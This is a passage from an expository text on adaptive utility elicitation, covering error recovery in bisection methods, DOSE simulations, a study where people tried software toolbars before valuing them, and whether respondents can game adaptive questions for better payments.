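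### What one early mistake does

Like ordinary bisection, the basic version of Bertani and colleagues' procedure never returns to a range it has ruled out. Suppose a woman's true utility for €54 in the three-curve example is 0.50, but she chooses the 40% gamble by mistake. After that, the program will never put her utility for €54 above 0.40, or her utility for €98 above 0.80. Every later gamble lies between the remaining limits, so her later answers can't reveal the mistake.

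Bertani and colleagues suggest adding a few questions to check the limits on the respondent's utility curve. In *validation*, the program asks about points on the final limits, as far as possible from the earlier questions. If the limits are right, she should take a gamble set at the upper limit and refuse one set at the lower limit. In *step-back*, the program also checks the limits as they stood several questions before the end. If her answers contradict each other, the program chooses the curve with the smallest total penalty for contradicted answers.

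In one illustration, a simulated respondent answered eight questions correctly and the next four wrongly. Three validation questions improved the estimated curve, but three step-back questions changed nothing because their answers happened to agree with the earlier ones.

The researchers then simulated 10,000 respondents in each of 28 settings with different types and rates of error. Validation helped mainly when respondents made many mistakes regardless of how close the options were. In the other settings, the extra questions often just added mistakes, and five were hardly better than three. Bertani and colleagues conclude that an experimenter may do better with a few questions that people answer attentively. That is a sensible default for short interviews, but it leaves an early mistake uncorrected.

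DOSE can recover from a mistaken answer more easily because, like Horstein's method, it makes some values less likely without ruling them out. In Chapman and colleagues' simulations, respondents made mistakes more often when the options were close in value. DOSE's estimates of risk aversion were off by 21% on average after ten questions and 15% after 20, compared with 37% for price lists. Ten DOSE questions were more accurate than price lists unless respondents were extremely inconsistent.

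Respondents' mistakes don't seem to have made the results much less stable. For risk aversion, the correlation between the two surveys was 0.43 among people the program rated as more consistent than the median, and 0.47 among the others. But the program judged consistency from only a few answers, and the ratings themselves had a correlation of just 0.22 between surveys, so the two groups may not have differed much in consistency.

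### Trying an outcome before judging it

People can also answer carefully and still be wrong about how much they would like something. Hui and Boutilier tried to prevent this in their PowerPoint study by letting people use both options before choosing. They turned a gamble with a 0.80 chance of the best toolbar into ten formatting tasks, eight with the best toolbar and two with the worst, in random order. The certain option was ten tasks with the toolbar being valued.

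The eight people who tried the toolbars gave most outcomes higher average utilities than did the 13 who only imagined the toolbars. The researchers found a significant difference when they tested all the averages together, but when they tested the 18 outcomes separately, only one difference was significant, and chance alone would produce about one.

Hui and Boutilier think people who only imagine the work underestimate how useful help is when they have to repeat a task. They acknowledge that their experiment cannot show which group's utilities were more accurate. They did not repeat the interviews or check whether either group's answers predicted which toolbars people would choose.

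Trying every option was also tiring. At 20 tasks per question, the maximum of 64 questions would require 1,280 tasks. Participants needed breaks to avoid confusing the options. Participants who only imagined the toolbars did not seem tired, but they sometimes contradicted their earlier answers.

The researchers therefore tested two shorter versions. Nine people had a training session and then answered every question by only imagining the options, which took 30 minutes on average. Their utilities were generally lower than those of people without training. Hui and Boutilier suggest that the session showed them how long it takes to search a toolbar, but not how much work the toolbar saves over many tasks. Another eight people had the training and then tried the options in the first five questions. This took an hour, half as long as the full version, and their utilities were closer to those of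 the people who had tried everything.

Five real trials may therefore be a good compromise, although the groups were too small to confirm this. Adaptive questioning would be especially useful here because each question takes so much effort. Hui and Boutilier measured every utility because they wanted to use the results to design later software, so their experiment doesn't show how many questions a program could skip.

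Turning a gamble into ten tasks also removes most of the risk. A person who chooses the option at 0.80 gets the good toolbar eight times out of ten, whereas a patient who takes an 80% chance of a cure is either cured or not. The method may avoid some distortion from probability weighting, but it measures how people value a mixture of experiences rather than a gamble. Trying out a disability for ten minutes also wouldn't show what years of it would be like.

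### Whether respondents can steer the questions

Economists often pay participants for one of their choices, picked at random. With a fixed list of questions, this gives people a reason to answer honestly, because no answer affects the other offers. But in an adaptive interview, a false answer can lead to better offers later.

Suppose a woman thinks an even chance of $10 or nothing is as good as $4 for certain. The program first offers her $5 instead of the gamble. If she honestly takes the $5, it offers $2.50 next, and she prefers the gamble. One of her two choices is picked for payment, so her answers are worth ($5 + $4)/2 = $4.50 to her on average. If she pretends to prefer the gamble to $5, the program offers $7.50 next, which she takes. Her answers are then worth ($4 + $7.50)/2 = $5.75, and the program estimates her value for the gamble at between $5 and $7.50.

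To do this, she has to realise that her answers affect later offers, work out which lie will help, and risk receiving the option she likes less. Ray and colleagues found that participants would have difficulty gaining from false answers, and saw no evidence that they tried. Chapman and colleagues accept that adaptive interviews don't generally guarantee that honesty is the best strategy, but think this matters little in practice. That seems right for ten quick questions with small stakes. People who take part repeatedly or compare notes would be more likely to work out how to gain by lying.

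Researchers can remove the incentive by drawing the paid question from a list they fix before the interview. If the woman has already answered that question, she gets what she chose, and if not, she answers it then. Her answers can no longer improve the offers she might be paid for. But each answer during the interview is less likely to determine what she gets, so she has less reason to think about it carefully.

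A patient who wants advice about her own treatment has little reason to steer the questions by lying, because the program recommends what is best for the utilities she states, and false answers would usually get her worse advice. But if a health service uses the answers to decide which drugs to fund, patients could exaggerate how bad their illness is to make a new treatment look more valuable. They could do this just as easily with a fixed list of questions.
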